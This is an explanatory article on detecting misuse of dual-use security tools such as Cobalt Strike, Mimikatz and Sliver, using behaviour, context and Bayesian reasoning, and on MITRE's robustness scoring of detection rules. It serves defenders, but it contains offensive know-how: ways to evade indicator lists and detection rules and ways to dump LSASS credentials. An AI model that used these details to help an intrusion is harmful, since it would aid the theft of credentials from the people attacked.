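# Behavioural detection of misuse of dual-use security tools

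## Dual-use security tools and the limits of indicator lists

A dual-use security tool is software used for authorised security testing or administration that intruders can also use without modification. Companies pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses they find. An attack made with the system owner's permission is called a penetration test, and a red-team exercise is a longer test that imitates a real adversary. The specialists need programs that scan networks, exploit flaws and extract passwords. Criminals and state hackers need the same capabilities and often download the same programs. A defender who finds such a program on a network therefore knows what it can do, but not who is running it or why.

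The simplest way to look for intruders is to match indicators, which are fixed traces of known threats, such as a file hash, an internet address, a domain or a tool's name. Behavioural detection instead uses the actions of a program, user or AI agent, alone or in sequence. Defenders combine it with context, the surrounding facts that change how likely an action is to be malicious, such as who did it, from where, with what permission, and what happened before and after. Detecting misuse of dual-use tools was already a problem before AI agents (models that pursue a task by running tools with little or no human input between steps), which now use the same software as people.

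### What the tools do

Scanners such as Nmap and Advanced IP Scanner probe a range of addresses and list which machines respond, and on which ports. Muncaster (2025), in *Managing the Threat from the Other Kind of ‘Dual-Use’ Technology*, describes security teams using them to inventory their own machines and check that firewall rules work. Intruders use the same scanners to look for a way into a network.

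The exploitation framework Metasploit combines a large library of exploits (code that takes advantage of a particular flaw) with payloads (code that runs after an exploit succeeds). The security company Rapid7 develops Metasploit and uses it in its own penetration tests. *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States*, a study by Hilt and Zahravi from the security vendor Trend Micro, lists the hacking group APT41 among Metasploit's other users.

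Once inside a machine, an attacker wants to keep control of it. Command-and-control frameworks make this possible with a small program on the compromised machine and a server that sends it orders. Sliver is a free framework, and Cobalt Strike is a commercial one. Red teams use them to simulate an intruder with established access, and the group TA551 has used Sliver in real intrusions.

Credential extractors collect data that lets someone log in to other systems. Mimikatz, for example, reads passwords, password hashes, PIN codes and Kerberos tickets (a Windows network's proof that a user has already logged in) from a computer's memory. Intruders use it to move from one compromised laptop to other systems, and testers use it to show a client how far such an intruder could get.

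Remote administration software is the most difficult kind of dual-use tool to deal with, because it is often already on the network for legitimate reasons. Microsoft's PsExec lets a support technician run a command on a colleague's computer remotely, but an intruder with a stolen password can use it to move from one computer to the next.

The supply of dual-use tools keeps growing. Hilt and Zahravi counted new repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub under the topic "post-exploitation", the stage after a break-in, and found 147 from 2018 and 255 from 2023. The count doesn't measure how many of these projects work or how many intruders have used one.

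### Where indicator lists work, and where they break

Indicator lists are still useful. The best case for them is in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and two different files practically never share one. Finding the hash of a known piece of malware therefore shows that the malware is present, and false positives, meaning alerts on legitimate activity, are "effectively nil".

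Lists are also cheap, and defenders can share them by email. Paine and colleagues give the example of a small manufacturer with only basic security that makes one critical component for a big contractor. It cannot afford analysts, but it can load a list that the contractor sends. On a larger scale, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs a filtering service for public bodies that blocks lookups of known malicious domains. In 2021 it blocked more than 160 million of 602 billion lookups. One new entry protects every organisation behind the filter at once, and defenders can search last year's logs for the same entry to find out whether an attacker already got in.

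For malware with no honest users, that is hard to beat. With dual-use tools, two things go wrong.

Attackers can easily change indicators. Changing one bit of a file produces a completely different hash, and anyone can modify and recompile an open-source tool. Hilt and Zahravi describe common methods. Some attackers keep the whole tool but encrypt it and wrap it in their own loader, which unpacks it directly into memory so that the recognisable file never touches the disk. Others remove the functions they don't need and scramble the text strings that antivirus rules look for. Enigma Stealer, a campaign against cryptocurrency workers, combined several public projects, including a modified demonstration driver that quietly removed Microsoft Defender's access to resources it needed. Lists of addresses and domains can be just as unreliable. APT41 used a red-team tool called GC2 that sends commands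 through Google Sheets and Google Drive, and few companies can block Google.

Indicator lists also produce false alarms, because an unchanged tool matches the list even when a legitimate tester is using it. Paine and colleagues concede this problem for remote administration software. The hash of an attacker's custom trojan is a precise indicator, but the hash of a common administration tool is only as useful as the defender's knowledge of who normally runs it. Support staff running the tool in working hours are probably doing their jobs, while its use by someone outside the support team, at an hour when that person is never at work, is suspicious. The hash correctly identifies the tool in both cases, but the tool's presence doesn't establish that there is an intruder.

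Together, these failures can cause an indicator list to flag the wrong person. A careful intruder can recompile Mimikatz so that it no longer matches the list, while a penetration tester using the stock version triggers an alert. Many intruders are careless, though, and Paine and colleagues rightly say that a defender who skips an easy-to-use indicator because the attacker might change it will miss intruders who would have been easy to catch.

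### The Pyramid of Pain

The original argument for detecting behaviour came from David Bianco's blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). In February 2013 the security company Mandiant had published a report on APT1, a Chinese espionage group, with long technical appendices. Bianco noticed that defenders were sharing the list of domain names and mostly ignoring the appendix on how the group's forty-odd tools behaved. He thought they had their priorities backwards, because an indicator's value depends on how much trouble losing it causes the attacker. He ranked the types of indicator on that basis, with the easiest to replace at the bottom and "tactics, techniques and procedures" (TTPs, how the attacker operates) at the top.

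His ranking concerns the attacker's costs only. Whether an authorised tester would match the same indicator is a separate matter, and it follows from what each level records:

| Level, from the bottom | What the attacker must do once defenders block it | Would an authorised tester match it too? |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Change any bit of the file | Yes, with the stock version of a tool |
| IP addresses | Move to another address or a proxy | Rarely, since testers have their own |
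| Domain names | Register and host a new name | Rarely |
| Network and host artefacts | Work out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure or recompile it | Often, with default settings |
| Tools | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it | Yes |
| TTPs | Learn new behaviour, or give up | Yes |

Bianco's example for the top level is an attack called Pass-the-Hash. Windows accepts a hashed form of a user's password in some logins, so an attacker who copies the hash from one machine can log in to others without learning the password. Many programs can do this, so an attacker whose program is blocked can switch to another. A defender who recognises the odd logins in the Windows logs catches the attack whichever program the attacker uses.

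Virtualization Review (2026) was still explaining the pyramid to readers in July 2026. MITRE, the non-profit behind the main public catalogue of attack techniques, developed a method from it for building sturdier detections, which *Summiting the Pyramid* describes (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024).

Bianco assumed that learning new behaviour is about the slowest thing a defender can force on an attacker, but that depends on whether somebody else has already done the learning. In December 2017, two researchers at Black Hat Europe presented process doppelgänging, a way of running malicious code under cover of a legitimate program. Hilt and Zahravi report that working examples soon appeared on GitHub, and by April 2018 Kaspersky's researchers had found the technique in a ransomware strain called SynAck. Four months is longer than it takes to change a hash, but adopting a published technique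 is far less work than starting from scratch.

Moving up the pyramid also has drawbacks for defenders. Paine and colleagues draw the same pyramid and add that precision usually falls towards the top, because many legitimate programs share a behaviour but very few share a hash. Detections at the top also need better-trained people to sort the results. Paine and colleagues acknowledge that the exact trade-off between the attacker's pain and the defender's precision still needs research.

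The right-hand column of the table shows the problem for dual-use tools. The levels that are hard to change describe how an attack works, and red teams copy those methods on purpose. Addresses and domains give some indication of who is attacking, but they are easy to change. Moving up the pyramid therefore helps to catch an intruder who recompiles his tools, but it doesn't stop testers from setting off alarms. The security company Red Canary excludes "confirmed testing" from the data behind its yearly ranking of threats, which suggests that tests do trigger its detections. Its *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) is based on more than 110,000 detected threats.

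### Technique, authorisation, scope

A defender who spots Pass-the-Hash has to settle three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

- **Technique:** which method of attack did somebody use? The answer comes from telemetry, the records of activity that computers, networks and services produce.
- **Authorisation:** did the system's owner give permission for a test? Permission is usually a written document with dates and conditions. It sits in a contract or a mailbox, and no network sensor records it.
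- **Scope:** did the permission cover this system and this action?

In a hypothetical case, a company hires a tester to attack its web shop. The tester runs Mimikatz on the shop's server, which is authorised and in scope. He then runs it on the payroll server, which is outside the scope of the authorised test. Later, a bored employee tries Mimikatz on her office laptop, without permission but probably without malice. Finally, an intruder runs it. The process records could look the same in all four cases. A perfect detector of credential theft would correctly raise an alert each time, but the company should respond differently to each one. MITRE's work on levels of context addresses part of this problem by sorting behaviours according to how much surrounding information a defender needs to judge them.

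The best measurement of the problem comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted 14.4 million network alerts by cause. The alerts were logged at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois from December 2020 to July 2022. Successful attacks caused 1,114 of them. Penetration tests and compliance audits by outside firms caused about 2.69 million, or roughly 2,400 for every alert from a successful attack.

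That ratio calls for caution because it counts alerts, not incidents, and scanning generates many alerts. Some 92% of the testers' alerts involved Log4j, a flaw in widely used logging software that was being widely scanned for in early 2022. Of the 1,114 attack alerts, 1,101 came from a single compromised database server. The data also come from only one research centre, which has an unusually open network. Still, the ratio is so lopsided that the problem would remain even if the ratio were much smaller.

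The centre's staff used the testing firms' internet addresses to identify alerts caused by hired testers, so they were relying on an indicator list to decide which activity was authorised. This works as long as the list is complete, but nobody had kept it complete. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the centre's automatic blocking system and never documented. Another 384 internal addresses were scanning other machines for reasons that nobody could immediately explain; some proved to be web crawlers, or scanners that other departments had set up without telling the security team. In these cases the technique was detected correctly, but its source had not been documented. An address also doesn't show whether a scan is within the agreed scope. If one of the hired firms had scanned a machine outside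 its contract, a filter on its address would presumably have dismissed the alert.

Yang and colleagues call an alert of this sort a benign trigger, meaning that the rule correctly matched the event but the event had a legitimate reason. They take the term from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of how security analysts see their alarms. At least 49% of alerts at the supercomputing centre were benign triggers. Better rules for detecting techniques would not have removed them, because the existing rules had already matched the techniques correctly.

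### Why good detectors produce mostly false alerts

Even before the question of permission arises, malicious events can be so rare that an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts. In an invented example, a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises about 10 true alerts (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990), so about 1% of its alerts are real.

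The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which in this setting reads:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alert | no attack)]

P(attack | alert) is the chance that an alert is real. People tend to confuse it with P(alert | attack), the detector's catch rate, and forget how rare attacks are. This is the base-rate fallacy, and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out its consequences for computer security. The paper considers a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If the detector catches everything and the false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alerts are real. Lowering the catch rate to 70% reduces that figure only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to around 2%, even if the detector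 still catches everything.

In the hypothetical network, too, raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% changes almost nothing, but lowering the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% makes about half the alerts real, with about ten false and ten true alerts a day. A defender with a month to improve the system would therefore nearly always do better to work on reducing false alarms.

Unfortunately, the two rates are linked. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, an earlier version of the article, points out that a looser rule catches more variants of an attack but also more innocent activity. Moving up the pyramid involves this trade-off. In Muncaster's article, the security executive Lawrence Pingree similarly complains that behavioural controls are noisy and misfire on authorised use of the tools.

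Axelsson's figures were assumptions, as he said himself. The supercomputing centre's alerts provide a rough check on them, but the result depends on what counts as an attack. Successful attacks made up about 0.01% of alerts, far below his 2%. But another 27% came from real attempts that failed, mostly scans from outside, and Axelsson's two daily intrusions were *attempted* ones. The alerts are therefore a decent signal that someone is trying to break in, but not that someone has succeeded.

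Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security analysts will tolerate, so he drew on research from power stations and paper mills. Most operators there seem to have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. If only 1% of alerts were real, analysts would probably ignore them.

### What a clue is worth

Context is the way out, and Bayes' theorem also shows how much a piece of context is worth. Suppose a defender has already established the technique and wants to know whether an attacker or a tester is behind it. Write the theorem once for "attack" and once for "test", divide one by the other, and the common term cancels:

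odds of attack after the clue = odds before × P(clue | attack) ÷ P(clue | test)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the clue is in an attack than in a test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tests outnumber attacks 20 to 1, so the odds of an attack start at 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. The defender then sees the account copying a large customer database to an outside server. Testers seldom do this because they can stop once they have proved access. If such copying is 30 times more likely in an attack, the odds rise to 30 to 20, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. That is high enough to justify a phone call, but probably not cutting off a server that customers depend on.

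The same formula applies to the detector in the earlier example. Its alert is 990 times likelier for a malicious event than for a harmless one (0.99 ÷ 0.001), which makes it a far stronger clue than the copied database. But the starting odds that an event is malicious are about 1 to 100,000, so even after an alert the probability is only 1%. A much weaker clue becomes useful once the defender has narrowed the question from "is this event malicious?" to "is this credential theft an attack or a test?"

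If a second clue is 10 times more likely in an attack than in legitimate use, it raises the odds of an attack from 1.5:1 to 15:1, or about 94%. Paine and colleagues make the same point without the algebra, advising that two vague indicators that appear together can justify more confidence than either alone. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the clues are independent. A login at three in the morning and a login from an unfamiliar country may both come from one tester who lives nine time zones away, and treating them as independent would make an attack seem more likely than it is.

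Evidence of permission lowers the odds of an attack. Suppose the defender finds a test booked for that server, that week, from that address, and such a record is 50 times more likely if the activity is a test than if it is an attack. The odds of an attack then drop from 1.5:1 to 0.03:1, a probability of about 3%. The factor of 50 holds only while intruders don't know about the booking. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms, and a week of penetration testing gives an intruder the same cover.

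## Cobalt Strike: telling pirated copies from licensed ones

Testers and intruders usually get a dual-use tool from the same place. Cobalt Strike is an exception, because testers have to buy it and many intruders run pirated copies. A defender who can tell a pirated copy from a licensed one may therefore not need to work out what its user is trying to do. Companies and police forces have worked on this approach for years, with some success.

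Raphael Mudge created Cobalt Strike in 2012, and the company now called Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. *Cobalt Strike* (Wray and Phipps, 2024) describes the tool as the de facto command-and-control platform for red teams across the US Department of Defense.

### The team server, Beacon and the check-in cycle

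Fortra's *Cobalt Strike User Guide* (2025) describes the tool's three main parts. The operator gives orders through a graphical client, which connects to the team server, a Linux machine that a team can share. The team server controls Beacon, the program that runs on the target computer.

Beacon has no permanent connection to the team server. Fortra's *What is the Cobalt Strike Beacon?* explains that the operator's commands wait in a queue until Beacon next checks in. Beacon then downloads the commands, runs them, returns the results and goes back to sleep. The exchange usually looks like web traffic on the network.

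The operator chooses how long Beacon sleeps between check-ins and can add jitter, which randomly varies the interval by up to a set percentage. With a sleep time of zero, Beacon checks in several times a second, which is convenient for live work but generates a lot of traffic.

Only one infected machine needs to connect outside the network, because Beacons can pass messages to each other over named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Operators can also place relays, called redirectors, in front of the team server, so the address in a victim's logs may belong to a relay.

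A configuration file called a Malleable C2 profile, a feature that Mudge added in 2014, controls what the traffic looks like. The profile also sets the check-in interval and Beacon's footprint in memory. Fortra's *Malleable C2* suggests that a red team can use the profile to blend in with a client's normal traffic, imitate a known hacking group to see whether the client would catch that group, or generate deliberately conspicuous traffic to find out whether anyone is watching.

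Criminals also use profiles, often with little effort. *Cobalt Strike, a Defender's Guide*, by The DFIR Report, a group that publishes detailed accounts of real intrusions, compares three break-ins from early 2021. The attackers used the same profile in all three, disguising Beacon's requests as downloads of jQuery, a very common piece of website code. In two of them, the attackers had also made security certificates with the same fake jQuery details. Although profiles can defeat indicator lists, these repeated details gave defenders a new indicator.

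### Vetting buyers and marking their copies

Fortra, the vendor, tries to keep Cobalt Strike away from criminals by screening every order and trial request. It asks whether the customer has a plausible use for the product and checks export customers against US government lists of prohibited parties. It also deliberately makes the trial version worse at evading defences.

Strategic Cyber, which sold Cobalt Strike before Fortra, described receiving a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department. The department was real, but the company couldn't see why a department like that would need the tool, so it refused. A few days later, a strangely worded follow-up arrived from the same address, under the sender name "Minolta Copier". The address matched a model of office printer. Concluding that someone had hacked the department, the company phoned to warn it.

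Vetting, however, does not affect copies that are already circulating. Recorded Future's *Identifying Cobalt Strike Servers* describes hackers downloading trials and cracking them to get the full version. Vetting may also fail to stop determined buyers. A vendor's blog post, Propelex's *Fortra Health and IAC Join Forces*, relays a 2021 investigation by the reporter Brian Krebs, in which one gang reportedly paid $30,000 for genuine licences and passed them on to other criminals. This is a second-hand account of a single case, but it describes the kind of customer that vetting should stop.

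For copies already in use, defenders can check the watermark. Every licensed copy has a four-byte number, the Customer ID, which Cobalt Strike writes into the Beacon files it generates. According to Fortra's *License Authorization Files*, the number doesn't appear in network traffic, and the software doesn't contact Fortra except to fetch updates. A defender therefore has to capture a Beacon and extract the number from it.

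An outsider can learn little from a Beacon's customer ID. Fortra's update server issues a new ID each time a customer runs the update program, so one red team can have a different ID on each of its servers. Only the vendor can connect an ID to a buyer, and Strategic Cyber's policy was not to share its records with private parties, or help them work out whose Beacon they had found, on an informal request. It did cooperate with valid legal process, but that takes too long for a company that has just found an unexplained Beacon on one of its servers.

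Analysts also use the watermark to group intrusions. Elastic's *Extracting Cobalt Strike Beacon Configurations* recommends this because two Beacons with the same number may come from the same operator. Careful intruders avoid this link. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, no two Beacons shared a watermark, according to a Microsoft analysis that The DFIR Report quotes.

Elastic traced one Beacon to an official release of Cobalt Strike 4.4 by checking the hash of the program file against Fortra's verification site, and concluded that the Beacon was made with a licensed version. The match shows that the file was genuine, but not who was using it or against whom.

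### Google's rules for old versions

In November 2022 Google tried to tell pirated copies of Cobalt Strike from licensed ones by their version. A pirated copy has no active licence and can't easily be upgraded. Google's researchers therefore believed that pirated copies were usually at least one release out of date, while paying customers had the latest one.

A team at Google collected every version of Cobalt Strike it could find, 34 releases in 275 distinct program files, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Making Cobalt Strike Pentesting Tool Harder to Abuse*. Each release contains between 10 and 100 ready-made attack components. Cobalt Strike reuses these components instead of building new ones for each attack, so the same recognisable code recurs. The team wrote 165 signatures in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files, and deliberately left out the current release. In Help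 Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*, Greg Sinclair of Google said the aim was to move the tool "back to the domain of legitimate red teams".

This is a clever way to make an indicator list distinguish between users of the same tool. Most rules for dual-use tools flag testers and intruders alike, but these should mostly flag intruders, as long as a copy's age is a good indicator that it is pirated.

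Version age is an imperfect proxy for piracy. Fortra runs a website that issues licence files for previous releases, so a paying customer can lawfully run an old version and set off Google's rules. A criminal with a current copy would not set them off. The rules also need constant updating, because each new release adds the previous one to the versions they should detect and may change the code that signatures look for. Version 4.8, released in March 2023, changed how Beacon files conceal their contents. Wray and Phipps found that the public tools for reading Beacon's settings became unreliable on the new files, and that nobody had updated them for the change by August 2024.

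### The court order and Operation Morpheus

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced a joint legal action with Fortra and Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among healthcare organisations. The action aimed to take away the criminals' servers, which would help everyone, whereas signatures protect only the organisations that install them.

Hospitals had good reason to join, since Microsoft linked the ransomware families associated with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The results included cancelled procedures and delayed chemotherapy.

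On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York granted the order. Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023) reports that it let the three organisations seize domain names and have internet addresses in the United States taken offline, including addresses that criminals moved to later. The claims included copyright infringement, because criminals had altered and abused both companies' code. Microsoft said the action targeted only cracked, legacy copies of Cobalt Strike and abused Microsoft software. That protected paying testers, but the copyright claims presumably would not have covered a gang with a genuine licence either.

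Police then did the same on a larger scale. During Operation Morpheus, in the last week of June 2024, the UK's National Crime Agency and partners from several countries acted against 690 instances of unlicensed Cobalt Strike, hosted by 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (about 86%) were offline. Private companies had contributed almost 1.2 million indicators. One week of takedowns could not be enough, because addresses and domains are among the easiest things for an attacker to replace, consistent with the Pyramid of Pain. Microsoft had said from the start that the criminals would try to come back.

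The campaign continued, and in March 2025 Fortra reported on two years of it in *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*. The company said that the number of unauthorised copies observed in the wild had fallen by 80% and that the partners had seized over 200 domains. The average time from detecting a copy to taking it down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

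An 80% drop is impressive if accurate, but the figure comes from the vendor, Fortra, which doesn't publish the underlying counts. The figure is also for the number of copies, though The Record's headline described it as a fall in "malicious use". The two can differ because one server can control Beacons in many victims' networks. Fortra does say that intruders now abuse the tool far less often, but it gives no number of intrusions. The figures also stop in early 2025, so they don't cover intruders' use of Cobalt Strike in the following year and a half.

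A week is also a long time for a victim. The DFIR Report found that operators usually started moving to other machines within minutes of getting Beacon running. A takedown a few days later may protect the next victim, but the current one needs to detect Beacon on its own network.

### Catching Beacon by its behaviour

The check-ins are an obvious place to start. Encryption can hide what Beacon sends, but a defender can still see when it makes contact.

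The jQuery Beacons slept for 45 seconds with a jitter of 37%. Assuming that jitter only shortens the wait, the gaps between check-ins would range from about 28 to 45 seconds. If every value in that range were equally likely, the gaps would average about 37 seconds, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 5 seconds. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives about 0.13. This ratio would be 1 for requests at completely random moments and 0 for a Beacon with no jitter, such as the five-second example from the research group Unit 42. The jitter therefore makes the timing less regular but doesn't hide the pattern. An infected machine would also check in about 2,350 times a day, which provides plenty of data.

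Lots of legitimate software also contacts its servers at regular intervals, including update checkers, mail programs and monitoring agents. A defender can reduce false positives by counting the machines that contact the same address, since an updater probably runs on hundreds of machines and a Beacon on one or two. Longer sleep intervals are harder to deal with, because a Beacon that checks in once a day leaves seven records in a week, too few to establish much of a pattern.

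A team server's IP address may not help tell a pirated copy from a licensed one. Unit 42 found a team server on a public cloud platform, where both red teams and attackers like to host them, and IP reputation services rarely flag big cloud providers.

Activity on the infected computer provides better clues. One is a Windows program started by another program that would have little reason to start it. Another is rundll32.exe running with no arguments, which The DFIR Report advises defenders to look for. Rundll32 is a standard part of Windows that runs code from a library file, and its command line normally specifies which file. When an operator runs one of Cobalt Strike's built-in tools, Beacon typically starts a temporary copy of rundll32.exe without arguments, inserts the tool's code into it, and collects the output through a named pipe.

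Process injection, which means inserting code into another running program, also lets an intruder hide inside a legitimate one. The DFIR Report saw it in every intrusion. Sysmon, a free Microsoft logging tool, can record one program opening another and starting a thread inside it, followed by the second program contacting the network. Any one of these events could be innocent, but the sequence is much harder to explain innocently.

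Injection is very difficult to spot using only the ordinary Windows security logs, without Sysmon. When The DFIR Report's analysts extracted password hashes with Cobalt Strike, Sysmon could log up to four kinds of event, while the security logs recorded only a process starting and stopping. Even Sysmon misses one of the steps when an attacker uses certain other injection methods.

Operators can change many of these traces, including the names of the pipes and the program that Beacon starts, but most don't. The DFIR Report rarely saw renamed pipes, although renaming them is easy. Attackers also tend to run the same commands soon after Beacon first checks in, probably often by script, to list the network's administrators, main servers and links to other networks. An administrator might run any of these commands, but it would be odd for an accountant's laptop to run them all just after contacting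 an unfamiliar server for the first time.

### Where each method goes wrong

Checks on the copy of Cobalt Strike and checks on behaviour fail in different cases. The results in the table are inferred from how each method works, and nobody has measured the two side by side.

| Who is at the keyboard | Checks on the copy | Checks on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed tester on agreed systems, current version | No alarm | Alarm |
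| Licensed tester on agreed systems, old version | Alarm | Alarm |
| Licensed tester on systems outside the scope | No alarm | Alarm |
| Intruder with an old cracked copy | Alarm | Alarm |
| Intruder with a genuine licence | No alarm | Alarm |
| Intruder with a different framework | Nothing to check | Often an alarm |

The signs in the behavioural column separate Beacon from ordinary software, but they can't separate an attack from a test because they are nearly the same in every row. Injected code is far more likely with Beacon than without it, but about equally likely whether a criminal or a consultant is running Beacon, so the likelihood ratio for attack versus test is close to 1. Fortra intends this similarity, saying that Cobalt Strike "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates". A red-team tool that behaved differently from malware would give defenders poor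 practice.

A licence can show that somebody bought Cobalt Strike, but not that they have permission to attack a particular server. That permission comes from the server's owner, and Fortra, the vendor, has no way of knowing what the tester and the client agreed.

Since version 4.8, Cobalt Strike has had guardrails, which Wray and Phipps describe as preventing a Beacon from running unless the computer matches a chosen address range, username, computer name or domain. A careful tester can use them to keep a stray Beacon from running outside the scope. But because the operator sets them, an intruder could also use them to restrict a Beacon to the victim, so guardrails don't prove that anyone gave permission.

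False alarms can also harm testers. Wray and Phipps recount an assessment in which a defender found a military red team's Beacon and uploaded it to a public malware-analysis website. The detection was correct, but a Beacon file contains settings such as its server address and licence identifier, and an outside researcher used the extracted data to attribute the file to a Defense Department red team. The details then spread across several analysis sites. If a team has set guardrails, the file can also reveal usernames and computer names from the network being tested. Asking the red team first would have avoided this, though defenders need a reliable way to do so.

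The last row of the table may matter most in the long run, since attackers can use other tools instead of Cobalt Strike. According to Help Net Security, some had already switched to Brute Ratel or DeimosC2 by the time Google published its rules in 2022. Spiegelman, in *Google Releases YARA Rules to Disrupt Cobalt Strike Abuse*, reports that others were replacing it with Sliver. Part of the 80% drop could therefore be due to criminals changing tools, which would do little to protect their victims. Fortra's figures don't show how large that part is.

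Vendors of other commercial frameworks have learned from Cobalt Strike's history. MDSec, which sells the Nighthawk framework, doesn't let prospective customers run a trial copy on their own machines, because trials are one of the most likely ways for a framework to leak. It also regards its high price and minimum order as a useful way to filter buyers.

None of that is possible with Sliver, which is free and so has no buyers to vet, no licences to check and no pirated copies to take to court. Google also published signatures for Sliver, but there are no paying customers for them to exclude. Detections built on Cobalt Strike's pipe names don't work on Sliver. Looking for regular check-ins and injected code should still work on many frameworks, since an operator has to get orders to the infected machine and will often want to hide there, but it will also flag red teams using Sliver.

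## MITRE's methods for judging a technique by its context

When someone uses a free tool such as Sliver, defenders have to judge what that person does on the machine. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group whose members include banks, a hospital company and security vendors, has published methods for this since 2023. One of its worked examples is the theft of credentials from Windows memory, for which Mimikatz is the best-known tool.

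### Credential theft from LSASS

Windows handles logins with a process called the Local Security Authority Subsystem Service (LSASS). It keeps credentials in memory while people are logged in, so that they don't have to retype a password for every shared folder. According to Red Canary's *LSASS Memory*, intruders looking for credentials typically target this process first. An intruder with administrator rights on one laptop can read that memory. If a support technician has just logged in to the laptop, the intruder may get credentials that work on every machine in the company.

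The simplest rule raises an alert when a program named mimikatz.exe starts, but an intruder can evade it by renaming the file. The intruder may not even need Mimikatz, because Windows Task Manager will save LSASS's memory to disk if an administrator right-clicks the process and chooses "Create Dump File". Rundll32.exe can do the same with a library that comes with Windows. The intruder can then copy the file and extract the credentials on another computer. A company can't treat Task Manager's name as a sign of an attack, because people also use the program for ordinary work.

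All these methods require a program to open LSASS with permission to read its memory. Sysmon can record this as event 10, along with the program's name and the access mask, a number that shows which rights the program received. Splunk's *Detect Credential Dumping through LSASS access* explains that the mask 0x1010 combines the right to read memory with the right to look up limited information about the process. A renamed or recompiled Mimikatz still needs to read LSASS memory, so a rule that checks for this access can detect it even when a rule that checks the program's name fails.

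A rule's reliability depends on how the defender writes it. MITRE's *CAR-2019-04-004*, an older rule for catching Mimikatz, triggers only when a program opens LSASS, receives one of five listed access masks, and has a call trace (the chain of code that led to the request) that matches a pattern typical of Mimikatz. MITRE calls the rule "overtuned" because a new version of Mimikatz or a change to its default settings could break the match.

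MITRE also offers a looser version without the call trace. To limit false positives, it treats a program as normal if it had already opened LSASS with those rights between seven and two days earlier, so it also ignores an intruder's program that did so. This version catches more kinds of theft but still produces more false positives, typically from software installers.

### Scoring a rule by how hard it is to evade

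MITRE's Summiting the Pyramid method, developed from Bianco's Pyramid of Pain, scores a detection rule's robustness, meaning how much effort an attacker needs to evade it. The score consists of a level from 1 to 5 and a letter. The levels below follow the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Observables Quick Search*, with some examples from its analysis of LSASS.

| Level | What the rule depends on | Example |
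|---|---|---|
| 5 | Something that the technique always produces | Registry entries that Windows keeps for scheduled tasks |
| 4 | Something that some ways of performing the technique produce | The access mask when a program opens LSASS |
| 3 | Tools or settings already inside the defender's systems | The account that ran the program |
| 2 | A tool that the attacker brings | The call trace of Mimikatz in its default configuration |
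| 1 | A value that the attacker can change easily | A file name, file hash or internet address |

The letter shows which layer of the system produces the record. A stands for an application, U for user mode (where ordinary programs run), and K for the kernel (the core of the operating system). Attackers find kernel records hardest to avoid. Sysmon's record of LSASS access gets a U.

Most rules combine several conditions, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* gives the arithmetic. If R is the robustness level, then:

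R(A AND B) = the lower of R(A) and R(B)

R(A OR B) = the higher of R(A) and R(B)

An attacker can evade a rule that joins two conditions with AND by avoiding the easier one, but has to avoid both if they are joined with OR. Adding a condition with AND can therefore make a rule both more precise and easier to evade. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives the example of a rule for ADFind, a tool for searching a company's directory of users and computers. The rule requires both ADFind's typical commands (level 2) and the file name adfind.exe (level 1). It scores 1U, because renaming the file is enough to evade it.

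The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *LSASS Memory* applies the same scoring method to the Mimikatz rule. The access masks are at level 4 and the call trace is at level 2, so the rule scores 2U. Removing the call trace raises it to level 4. The paper also limits the rule to the masks 0x1010 and 0x1410, because most of the harmless access in its test environment used 0x1fffff, which grants full access.

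They then added a filter to ignore access by Windows's SYSTEM account, which mostly does routine work. The filter depends on a level-3 setting, so the final rule scores 3U. They accepted the lower score to reduce false positives, and they acknowledge that an intruder can hide by acting as a trusted account. This is a real weakness because an intruder with administrator rights can often obtain SYSTEM rights too.

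The two masks in the shortened list would also miss a request for full access to LSASS, as in a suspicious PowerShell command that Red Canary gives as an example. MITRE's *Detection of Credential Dumping from LSASS Memory via Access and Dump Sequence* (2025) addresses this with a sequence in which an unusual program opens LSASS with full access and then dumps the memory, creates a file or changes the registry. Full access alone is a weak clue because many harmless programs request it, but the later steps narrow down the matches.

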